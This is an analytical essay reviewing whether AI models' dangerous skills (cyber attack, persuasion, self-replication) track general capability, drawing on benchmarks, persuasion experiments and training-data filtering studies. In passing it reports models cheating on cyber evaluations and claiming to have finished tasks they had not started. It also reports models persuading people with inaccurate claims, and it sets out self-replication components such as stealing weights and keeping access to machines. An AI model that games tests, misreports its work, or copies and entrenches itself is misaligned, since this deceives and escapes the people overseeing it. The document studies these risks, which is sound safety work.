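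Cyber skill may follow some general capabilities more closely than others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested seven models on both cyber and general benchmarks in its late-2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Across these models, scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, have a correlation of 0.74 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software. The correlation is 0.56 with GPQA, a set of science questions, and only 0.27 with MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge.

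Another seven models appear in two CAISI evaluations from 2026. The models' scores on a newer set of hacking puzzles have a correlation of 0.97 with their scores on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. The correlation is 0.75 with SWE-bench Verified, 0.87 with GPQA and 0.61 with a test of competition mathematics.

Seven models are too few to establish the order of these correlations. For the correlation of 0.74, for instance, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.96. The knowledge and mathematics tests are also close to saturation, which would weaken their correlations with any harder test. Even so, a general score that includes plenty of practical programming probably predicts cyber skill better than one based mostly on exam questions.

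### The Cyber-ECI and the two models ahead of trend

Epoch AI built its Cyber-ECI to find out whether Anthropic had exaggerated the advance in Mythos Preview. It gathered published scores on about fifteen benchmarks, including AISI's puzzles and cyber ranges, Cybench, ExploitBench and private tests run by several companies. Most measure exploit development, and only one explicitly concerns defence.

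Before combining the scores, Epoch adjusted them for tasks that no model could complete. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 flaws, but its makers estimate that only 60–70% of them can lead to a full exploit. Epoch therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, so a model that exploited 39% of the flaws would score 60%.

The benchmarks also differ in how many attempts they allow. Some use the success rate of a single attempt, while others count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance per attempt would solve a task within 16 attempts 97% of the time. This difference needn't bias the index if every model gets the same number of attempts on a given benchmark, because the fitting program estimates a lower difficulty for benchmarks that allow more attempts.

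Epoch combined the results using a modified version of the method it uses for other fields, then compared each model's score with a straight trend line for the period since early 2025. A model's lead in months is its distance above the line divided by the line's monthly rise. For instance, if the trend rose by 1.5 points a month, a model 10.5 points above it would be seven months ahead.

Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. At the doubling rate AISI measured before these models, the length of cyber task a model could complete would almost triple in seven months.

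This gap between the two models did not appear on AISI's puzzles, where GPT-5.5 matched an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved before training ended. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners was stronger. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, compared with 3 of 10 for the early checkpoint. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

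A model's lead on the Cyber-ECI counts as a residual only to the extent that it exceeds the model's lead in general capability, and Mythos Preview was also ahead in general capability. Anthropic reports that its Mythos models lie above the general trend on its own version of the ECI, which it builds from internal test results. The general lead may have been fairly small on software tasks, since adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened AISI's estimate of the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. If Mythos Preview were three months ahead of the general trend, about four months of its cyber lead would be specific to cyber, but given Epoch's interval, that figure could be anywhere from zero to ten months.

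Mythos Preview can be compared directly with GPT-5.5, without the trend lines. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes both models' results on seven general benchmarks, where Mythos Preview averaged 91% and GPT-5.5 averaged 90%. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on CAISI's hacking puzzles, with 71% to Mythos Preview's 66%. Some of the general benchmarks are nearly saturated and may hide a difference in general capability. Even so, a small general lead would hardly explain why Mythos Preview was so much better at exploits and no better at puzzles.

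The size of a model's cyber residual therefore depends on which tests the index includes. The Cyber-ECI consists largely of exploit development tests, at which Mythos Preview excels. With more puzzles and fewer exploits in the index, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 would probably have been smaller.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Attackers must find a flaw before they can exploit it, but the evidence that Mythos Preview was a sudden advance is much weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. According to Epoch, no unsaturated benchmark measures how well models find flaws in source code. The best substitute is the number of flaws companies report. Across 21 notable organisations with access to Mythos Preview, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

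These organisations also had far more to spend on the search. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. If an older model would have found one serious flaw for every $1,000, then spending ten times as much could have greatly increased the number of flaws found without any improvement in the models. Measuring the improvement would require testing old and new models with the same budget and on the same code.

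Tests on curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, suggest that older tools were already good at finding flaws. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. The security company AISLE claims that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already chosen the code to examine.

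Epoch thinks the main improvements in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. A model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. This could save a company a lot of time, because people have to examine every report. If each report takes an hour to check, finding 100 real flaws among 1,000 reports takes 1,000 hours, while finding them among 125 reports takes 125 hours.

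The two skills are most clearly separate in Claude Opus 5. It scored 162.1 on Anthropic's general index and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with 95% intervals that overlap almost completely. On OSS-Fuzz, the two models made some progress on nearly the same share of targets, but Mythos 5 produced 13 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 4. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a complete exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Deliberate cyber training or other differences between the models could explain why Mythos 5 was better at producing complete exploits.

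Anthropic treats partial success on the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox tests as a measure of how well a model finds flaws. This is reasonable for OSS-Fuzz, where the model starts without hints, but less convincing for Firefox, where Anthropic supplies the crashes and the model has to decide which ones are useful.

On AISI's cyber ranges, Opus 5 did about as well as the Mythos models, as expected from its general score. An early checkpoint completed the range The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a similar network with some basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. On average, however, it completed fewer steps than the Mythos models. AISI builds these ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software and configuration errors, so a model that plans well and keeps going may succeed without being exceptional at developing exploits.

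### Zero per cent on CyScenarioBench

The security company Irregular built CyScenarioBench to test whether a model can plan and carry out an operation with many dependent stages. Its simulated networks include monitoring and employees. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training. A run counts as a success only if the model completes the whole operation.

Epoch collected results from several developers. Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%. Gemini 3 Pro was at a disadvantage because it dates from late 2025, about half a year before Mythos 5. But age can't explain Muse Spark's score, because Meta released it in the same month as Mythos Preview.

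Both models that scored zero were flagship general-purpose models, so their scores appear to be far below what their general capabilities would predict. The size of the gap is hard to judge because Mythos 5's general score of 161.3 comes from Anthropic's own index, and Anthropic warns that scores on this index aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public scores.

The format of the test may also exaggerate the difference. If an operation has ten stages and a model has a 90% chance of completing each one, it will complete the whole operation about 35% of the time. A model with a 60% chance at each stage will succeed less than 1% of the time. The second model's success rate at each stage is two-thirds of the first's, but its overall score will almost certainly round to zero.

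The gap between two of Anthropic's models also looks much larger on an all-or-nothing test than on one that gives partial credit. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit, Claude Sonnet 5 reached an average of 4.18 milestones, about a quarter fewer than Opus 4.8's 5.56. On nine of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, which are scored all-or-nothing, Sonnet 5 scored 3.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 24.4%.

A score of zero also doesn't rule out some ability. If a developer made 30 attempts and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. Elicitation adds to the uncertainty because some developers may have worked harder than others to get the best from their models or removed refusals more thoroughly, though Irregular told Epoch that the developers' figures are comparable.

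Scores also depend on the choice of scenarios. On the nine scenarios that Anthropic used for Opus 5, Opus 5 scored 33.7% and Mythos 5 scored 47.0%, a gap of 13 points. Comparing Opus 5's score with the older figure for Mythos 5, 36.7%, would make the gap appear to be only 3 points.

### Open-weight models: overall lag and cyber lag

Government testers often express a model's capability as a lag, the time since the leading models reached the same level. If cyber skill followed general capability exactly, a model's cyber lag would equal its overall lag. CAISI and AISI have tested three recent open-weight models from Chinese developers:

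| Model | Overall lag (CAISI) | Cyber result (CAISI) | Cyber result (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | 32% on hacking puzzles; no lag in months | 5 months on short tasks; more than 7 on The Last Ones |
| GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | About 4 months | 4 months on short tasks; nearly 7 on The Last Ones |
| Kimi K3 | No figure | 32% on ExploitBench; no lag in months | Step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones; no lag in months |

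The lags for GLM-5.2 in the two CAISI columns are based on the release dates of the models CAISI matched it with. In June 2026, its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was two months closer to the frontier in cyber than in general capabilities. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of nearly seven months on The Last Ones, which would put GLM-5.2 slightly further behind in cyber, so the direction of its residual depends on whether the test uses short or long tasks.

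These estimates are also rougher than they look. CAISI fitted separate models to the overall and cyber results, so points on the two scales aren't directly comparable. Leading models may be released only a month or two apart, so matching GLM-5.2 with the next model could remove the difference between its overall and cyber lags.

The choice of general benchmarks can change whether a model looks weak at cyber for its general level, as happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported itself, V4 Pro seemed as capable as models released about two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included private ones, measured a lag of about eight months. For cyber, AISI measured lags of five months and more than seven. The model therefore seems unusually weak at cyber for its general level if one uses DeepSeek's general results, but about as good as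 expected, or slightly better, if one uses CAISI's. CAISI's overall score isn't fully independent of cyber skill, though, because cyber was one of the five fields it covered.

Moonshot AI's models have been weaker in cyber than would be expected from their knowledge scores. In late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro and 40.0% on Cybench, while GPT-5 scored 89.8% and 73.5%. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored lower than Kimi K2 Thinking on MMLU-Pro and GPQA but solved more Cybench puzzles.

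Kimi K3, released in July 2026, fits the same pattern. In FUSE's test of biology and chemistry, it came within two points of GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the frontier at attacking software. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it completed exploits for none of the 41 flaws, while the best models completed exploits for about 20. Kimi K3 was still ahead of GLM-5.2 on both tests and finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

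Nearly saturated knowledge tests could produce part of this pattern by hiding real differences in general capability. The Decoder suggests another possible cause, distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model. A developer could acquire a stronger model's knowledge fairly easily this way, but might have more trouble acquiring its cyber skills, because those require long sequences of successful actions that the stronger model's safeguards would often block. This would weaken the correlation between dangerous and general capabilities, but the cyber results alone can't show that any distillation took place.

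Lags also depend on whether evaluators give models equal numbers of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, or equal budgets. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success, 70 runs would have about a 76% chance of producing at least one success. Extra runs would not help if the model lacked a skill that one stage required.

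### How token budgets change the result

Evaluators limit the number of tokens a model may use, to control costs and make results comparable. A low limit can end an attempt that would have succeeded. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it over a capability threshold.

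AISI saw a similar pattern on its cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance kept rising with larger inference compute budgets, without levelling off.

Larger token budgets help newer models more, so they affect comparisons between models as well as scores. Suppose an older model solves 30% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and a newer one solves 40%. Suppose also that each doubling of the budget adds two points to the older model's score and six to the newer one's. After four doublings, at 40 million tokens, the models solve 38% and 64%. The larger budget alone has widened the gap from 10 points to 26.

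Extra tokens may make much less difference on a general benchmark with short answers. An evaluator who increased the token budget only for the cyber tests would therefore find large positive residuals for the newest models. With a small budget, the same models' cyber scores might be typical for their general level. AISI notes that METR's results suggest extra tokens may not keep helping on all software engineering tasks, so even coding scores might not rise along with cyber scores.

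According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, token budgets also affect how fast models appear to improve. The Decoder reports that AISI found much faster progress at higher budgets and treats the doubling time as partly a product of the budget chosen. AISI's cyber time horizons use a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which the institute says understates what the models can do. At a higher limit, the cyber and software doubling times might no longer be similar.

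When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. Something other than the token budget therefore probably explains their longer lags on The Last Ones, but AISI couldn't tell whether the models lacked a particular cyber skill or had trouble staying on task during a long operation.

### Saturated tests and GPT-6 Astra

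AISI adopted its low token limit partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate time horizons. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks estimated at eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The longest task was only 12 hours, so these results can't show how much longer a task either model could complete.

Undefended ranges have the same weakness. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI warned that such ranges would soon no longer distinguish between the strongest models. It then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra has since solved.

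Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how different the same advance can look on easy and hard tests. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tasks, one of them FrontierCyber, in which models attack real, current products with no planted flaws:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
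| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: challenges solved, out of 226 | 34 | 86 |

On the network attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra could have improved by at most six points, so a researcher using only those tasks would have found a tiny cyber advance whatever the model's real ability. The harder tests left more room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were about 3.9 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyScenarioBench and 3.5 times on FrontierCyber, so the gap between the models was fairly consistent across two very different kinds of test.

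Both models had plenty of room to improve at evading detection, so saturation can't explain why this skill stayed the same. Irregular doesn't give a reason. If the result is reliable, a large general improvement can raise some attack skills greatly and leave others unchanged. There was also no improvement in FrontierCyber's hardest category, where neither model solved any challenges.

OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra fits the by-product explanation. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published before the model's release, reported significant advances in both coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI (2026) later classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its safety framework. But OpenAI's report doesn't show whether the gains in coding and cybersecurity had a common source.

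GPT-6 Astra's rank among general-purpose models is less clear than its cyber progress. OpenAI's published figures put it fourth on the Intelligence Index, a general score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra*. When Artificial Analysis revised the index a few days after the launch, the model shared first place. A revision to a general index could therefore change a model's cyber residual considerably, even without new tests of its cyber skills.

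High cyber scores can also include successes that don't reflect attack skill. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some benchmarks try to catch this by having a model judge whether each exploit used the intended flaw, but when Anthropic ran ExploitGym, the judge was the same model being tested. If stronger models are better at cheating or more lenient towards their own work, this will inflate the correlation between cyber and general scores.

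Models may also score higher because they read about the flaws during training. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws, though the new tasks may just be harder. Mythos Preview's lead on the Cyber-ECI came partly from a large improvement on ExploitBench, so testing models on new flaws would help show how much of that lead came from memory.

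## Persuasion and self-replication

Cyber attack skills seem closely linked to general capability, partly because both depend on programming. Persuasion and self-replication, two very different skills, can be used to test whether the link extends further. Whether persuasion succeeds depends on the listener as well as the argument. Self-replication, in which a model sets up a working copy of itself on another computer, mostly involves systems administration, with some theft and fraud.

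### Persuasion and scale

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model instructed to change their view, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is how much these participants' average final rating differed from that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

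The researchers compared this effect with the compute used in each model's pre-training, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of text. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with an effect 1.59 percentage points larger (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

The relation was clearest among models that differed in little besides size. Hackenburg and colleagues used a single procedure to turn open-weight models of different sizes into chatbots, and among these the gain was 1.83 points. Among models that their own developers had post-trained (given the further training that turns a pre-trained model into a product), the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. AISI, which took part in the study, later wrote that persuasiveness increases with scale in both groups, but the data don't establish this for the models post-trained by their developers.

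The last experiment included four such models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 points. GPT-4.5, with an estimated five to six times the compute, had an effect of 10.51, and Grok-3, with about twelve times the compute, had an effect of 9.05. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March version, had the smallest effect, at 8.62.

Several changes had more effect than a tenfold increase in compute:

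| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the pre-training compute | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one (direct comparison) | 3.50 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, developers' own versions | 0.63 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations, open-weight models | 0.26 (not significant) |
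| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |

If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, matching the 3.50-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o would take about 160 times the compute. Personalisation, a common worry, never added more than one point, whether the researchers gave the model information about the participant or trained it on such information.

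The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to shift their opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o.

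This is a serious problem for anyone using a general score as a proxy. Selecting among replies doesn't change the model's parameters, so Llama's general score would have stayed the same while its persuasive effect rose by half. However, the method needed a selector that was itself a version of a much larger model, and training it required tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion.

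The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is weaker evidence against a general score, because OpenAI's later post-training may also have improved the model's general scores, and a general index would then have reflected some of the change. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with compute, not with an index such as the ECI. Their results show that compute is a poor guide to persuasion among models with different post-training, but a general capability score might be a better one.

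### Newer models and different prompts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of people supporting an immigration policy by 22.4 percentage points, compared with 18.8 for Grok 4 and 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. Overall, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, even though xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3.

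Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. They contrast their results with an earlier study, in which AI was no more persuasive than humans. This contrast is evidence that persuasiveness rises with general capability across generations of models, but not that it does so among models released at about the same time. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, also found recent reasoning models significantly more persuasive than earlier generations, although they tested persuasion on other language models.

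The models' ranking also depended on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues told the models only to persuade, GPT-4.1 came second of four. When they used the instruction about facts and evidence that had worked well for Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.1 came last, and its effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better with that instruction. An evaluator who used one prompt for every model could therefore make GPT-4.1 look unusually weak or fairly strong for its general capabilities, depending on the prompt they chose.

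### Models against expert persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people in earlier studies. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that newer models were clearly more persuasive than people, even experts. They ran four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

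The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points (interval 3.1 to 6.1) and the canvassers by 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5). In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

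The models' advantage seems to have come largely from volume. They averaged 294 words per reply, written in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers then coached the debaters on the AI that had beaten them and limited some of the models to human speed and length. The limited models and the coached debaters were equally persuasive (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut the models' factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

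Persuasion might follow general capability only loosely, partly because even fairly weak language models can write quickly and at length, which general benchmarks don't measure. A more knowledgeable model can supply more relevant claims, which may be why scale still helps, but a developer can also get more claims by changing the prompt or post-training.

The accuracy results suggest another reason. On most general benchmarks, models score only for correct answers, but they can persuade people without being correct. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could rarely tell which models or people were making things up. In the 2025 experiments, the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Telling it to use facts and evidence lowered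 that share further, from 78% to 62%.

False claims don't seem to be more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. A model may answer exam questions correctly and still make inaccurate claims in an argument, so its general score might not reflect the loss of accuracy.

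### The components of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* is a set of 20 evaluations that cover four abilities a model would need to replicate on its own:

| Ability | Example task |
|---|---|
| Obtaining its own weights (trained parameters) | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures |
| Obtaining money or computing resources | Open an account with a cloud computing company |
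| Replicating onto new computers | Install a copy that can then install another copy |
| Persisting there | Build a system for controlling a network of machines |

When AISI first tested seven frontier models, the best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so the success rate on a single attempt may have been much lower.

On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI also tested models on general software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. The best models completed less than 5% of these in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025.

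Both increases are a little over 20 points a year, but similar rates are only weak evidence of a common cause, as with the cyber and software time horizons. A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are, and AISI doesn't name these models either.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier edition of the report by Liu and colleagues, found that larger models within a family were more successful at replicating themselves. Those with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters reached success rates of about 70–80%. The relation between size and success was weaker across developers, and according to the report, risk should not be judged from capability alone.

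Differences between the tests may explain why models had a success rate of 70–80% in one, while AISI found that even the best models struggled to replicate onto new computers. In the 2025 report, models could use Kubernetes, standard software for running programs across many machines. Starting a copy with such tools is much easier than obtaining the weights, money and machines first.

### From the components to the whole

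A model that can do 60% of the component tasks is much less than 60% likely to complete the whole process. As in multi-stage cyber attacks, each stage adds another chance of failure. With an independent 60% chance at each of the four stages, a model would complete all four only 13% of the time. Uneven abilities lower the chance further. A model with an 80% chance at three stages and no chance at the fourth also averages 60%, but it would never complete the process.

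The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the five best models of late 2025 did well at obtaining computing resources and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them.

Retries could raise the chance of success, but a real cloud company might close the model's account after the first failure. Many of AISI's tasks also use simulated companies and simplified security, while a model outside the test would have to complete every stage without anyone noticing. *SOCK* (2025) criticises earlier self-replication experiments for similar reasons, such as often leaving out persistence and the cost of computing.

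Failure on a component may be more informative, because a model that can't do one necessary step can't complete the process by that route. But some low scores may reflect unwillingness instead of inability. AISI saw models refuse tasks after noticing that they were in a simulation, skip steps that seemed unethical, and claim to have finished work they hadn't started.

High scores also don't mean that a model would replicate without instructions. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) measured how often and how severely more than 20 AI agents replicated out of control under realistic working pressures. It found that their success rate at replication was a poor proxy for this risk.

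AISI's figures are also about a year old. Models have since become much better at breaking into networks, which would help them steal weights, so their scores on some components have probably risen.

### What might tie a skill to general capability

These cases suggest the hypothesis that dangerous skills follow general capability most closely when they use the same sub-skills as ordinary work, when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, and when customers will pay for something similar.

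The simplest part of the explanation is that dangerous and general capabilities share sub-skills. Setting up a cloud server is routine engineering work and one of the parts of self-replication that models do best. Any improvement in general coding or computer use should help with it. Persuasion requires knowledge and clear writing, as ordinary tasks do, but it also depends on how many claims the model makes and how the listener reacts.

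Automatic checking lets developers train a model on huge numbers of attempts without a person judging each one. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes progress as especially rapid in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation. Programs can check many mathematical answers and most code, but measuring a change of opinion requires people. However, automatic checking can also weaken the correlation between persuasion and general capabilities. Once Hackenburg and colleagues had a model that predicted changes of opinion, they could make other models more persuasive without improving their other capabilities.

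Commercial demand might explain why some skills that programs can easily check lag behind. Companies want models that can manage servers, but few need those models to evade detection. Keeping access to machines was one of the weak stages in AISI's tests, and evading detection was the attack skill that barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests. But both skills may lag simply because they are harder. Demand also can't be the whole explanation, because persuasion seems to follow general capability only loosely, even though advertisers and fundraisers would pay for a persuasive model.

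The correlation between dangerous and general capabilities should be weaker when the outcome also depends on a person, who has to do the laboratory work in biology or be convinced in persuasion. It should also be weaker when a small addition, such as a prompt or a program that selects replies, can improve the dangerous skill without changing the model's general score.

There are too few cases to test this hypothesis properly, and the features often occur together. Cyber attacks and much of self-replication share sub-skills with paid work that programs can check, so researchers can't use them to tell which feature matters most. Shared sub-skills might be enough if a single underlying ability explains most of a general score, but automatic checking and customer demand should matter more if scores rise together because developers train many separate abilities. Researchers could learn more by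 comparing named models' general scores with their results on a skill that programs can check but customers don't want, such as persistence in RepliBench.

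## Whether developers can separate the two on purpose

Nearly all the models in the correlation studies come from developers with similar data and customers. Their scores for dangerous and general capabilities might rise together because the abilities are inseparable, or only because developers train models in much the same way. Experiments can distinguish these explanations better than correlations can. If researchers train two models identically except for one change, any difference in the scores must come from that change or from chance. If the change lowers the dangerous capability score but not the general one, the two can be separated, even if they are highly correlated across the industry.

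### Filtering the training data

Language models learn facts from text, so the most direct way to keep a model from learning dangerous biology is to remove the relevant text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained a baseline model on all the data and other models on filtered versions.

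The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for key terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 scientific papers on biology closely related to the hazardous topics. More than nine in ten documents passed this check. The rest went to a small classifier, because harmless pages, such as advice on covering coughs, may also contain words like "pathogen". Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

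The stronger version of the filter did not use the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a final stage with higher-quality text. The weaker version used the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed 5.0% of the documents and kept nearly half of the flagged ones.

The baseline answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, where guessing would give a quarter. The filtered models did no better than chance on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions. They also scored below the baseline on multiple-choice questions, though the drop was smaller. They showed no apparent loss on general tests of common sense, text completion and academic subjects outside biology.

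These models are a clear exception to the close link that *Safetywashing* found between WMDP scores and general capability. Models with similar general scores can differ greatly in hazardous knowledge if one was not trained on the relevant documents. For knowledge, at least, the correlation seems to depend on what developers put in the training data. But the finding that filtering caused no loss covers only abilities outside biology, and a filter that removes about one document in twelve probably removes some useful biology too.

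O'Brien and colleagues also tested how lasting the removal was by training the models further on related biology text. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. This isn't much protection in absolute terms, since 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' original training data. The researchers accept that an attacker able to do this much training could do more. They think good data would be harder to get, because producing the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and truly hazardous material would require even scarcer expertise.

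Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the other on data without documents that a classifier had marked as harmful CBRN material. They replaced the missing documents so both models saw the same number of examples. Accuracy on WMDP questions was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it.

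Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. That is accurate, but the margin was small to begin with. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 12% of the answers without filtering and 8% with it. We can't infer from this how well filtering would work on a model that knows a lot.

Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some filter settings and falling at others. The classifier gave every document a harmfulness score and the researchers removed those above a cut-off, so they could choose how strict to be. Too strict a cut-off mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. We would expect this pattern if knowledge separates by degrees, with programming far from weapons chemistry and undergraduate chemistry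 fairly close to it.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. One classifier did best on artificial test documents, but when the researchers added it as a second check, the filtered model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones. They didn't test whether further training could restore the lost knowledge.

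### Filtering larger models

Neither experiment used a model near the frontier, and filtering may become less effective as models grow. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that larger models learn more from each example, so a small amount of mislabelled text could be enough to give them a dangerous capability. For example, if a training set contains 100 million words of hazardous text and a filter catches 98% of it, two million words remain. Even if a small model learned little from those words, a much larger one might learn most of what they contain.

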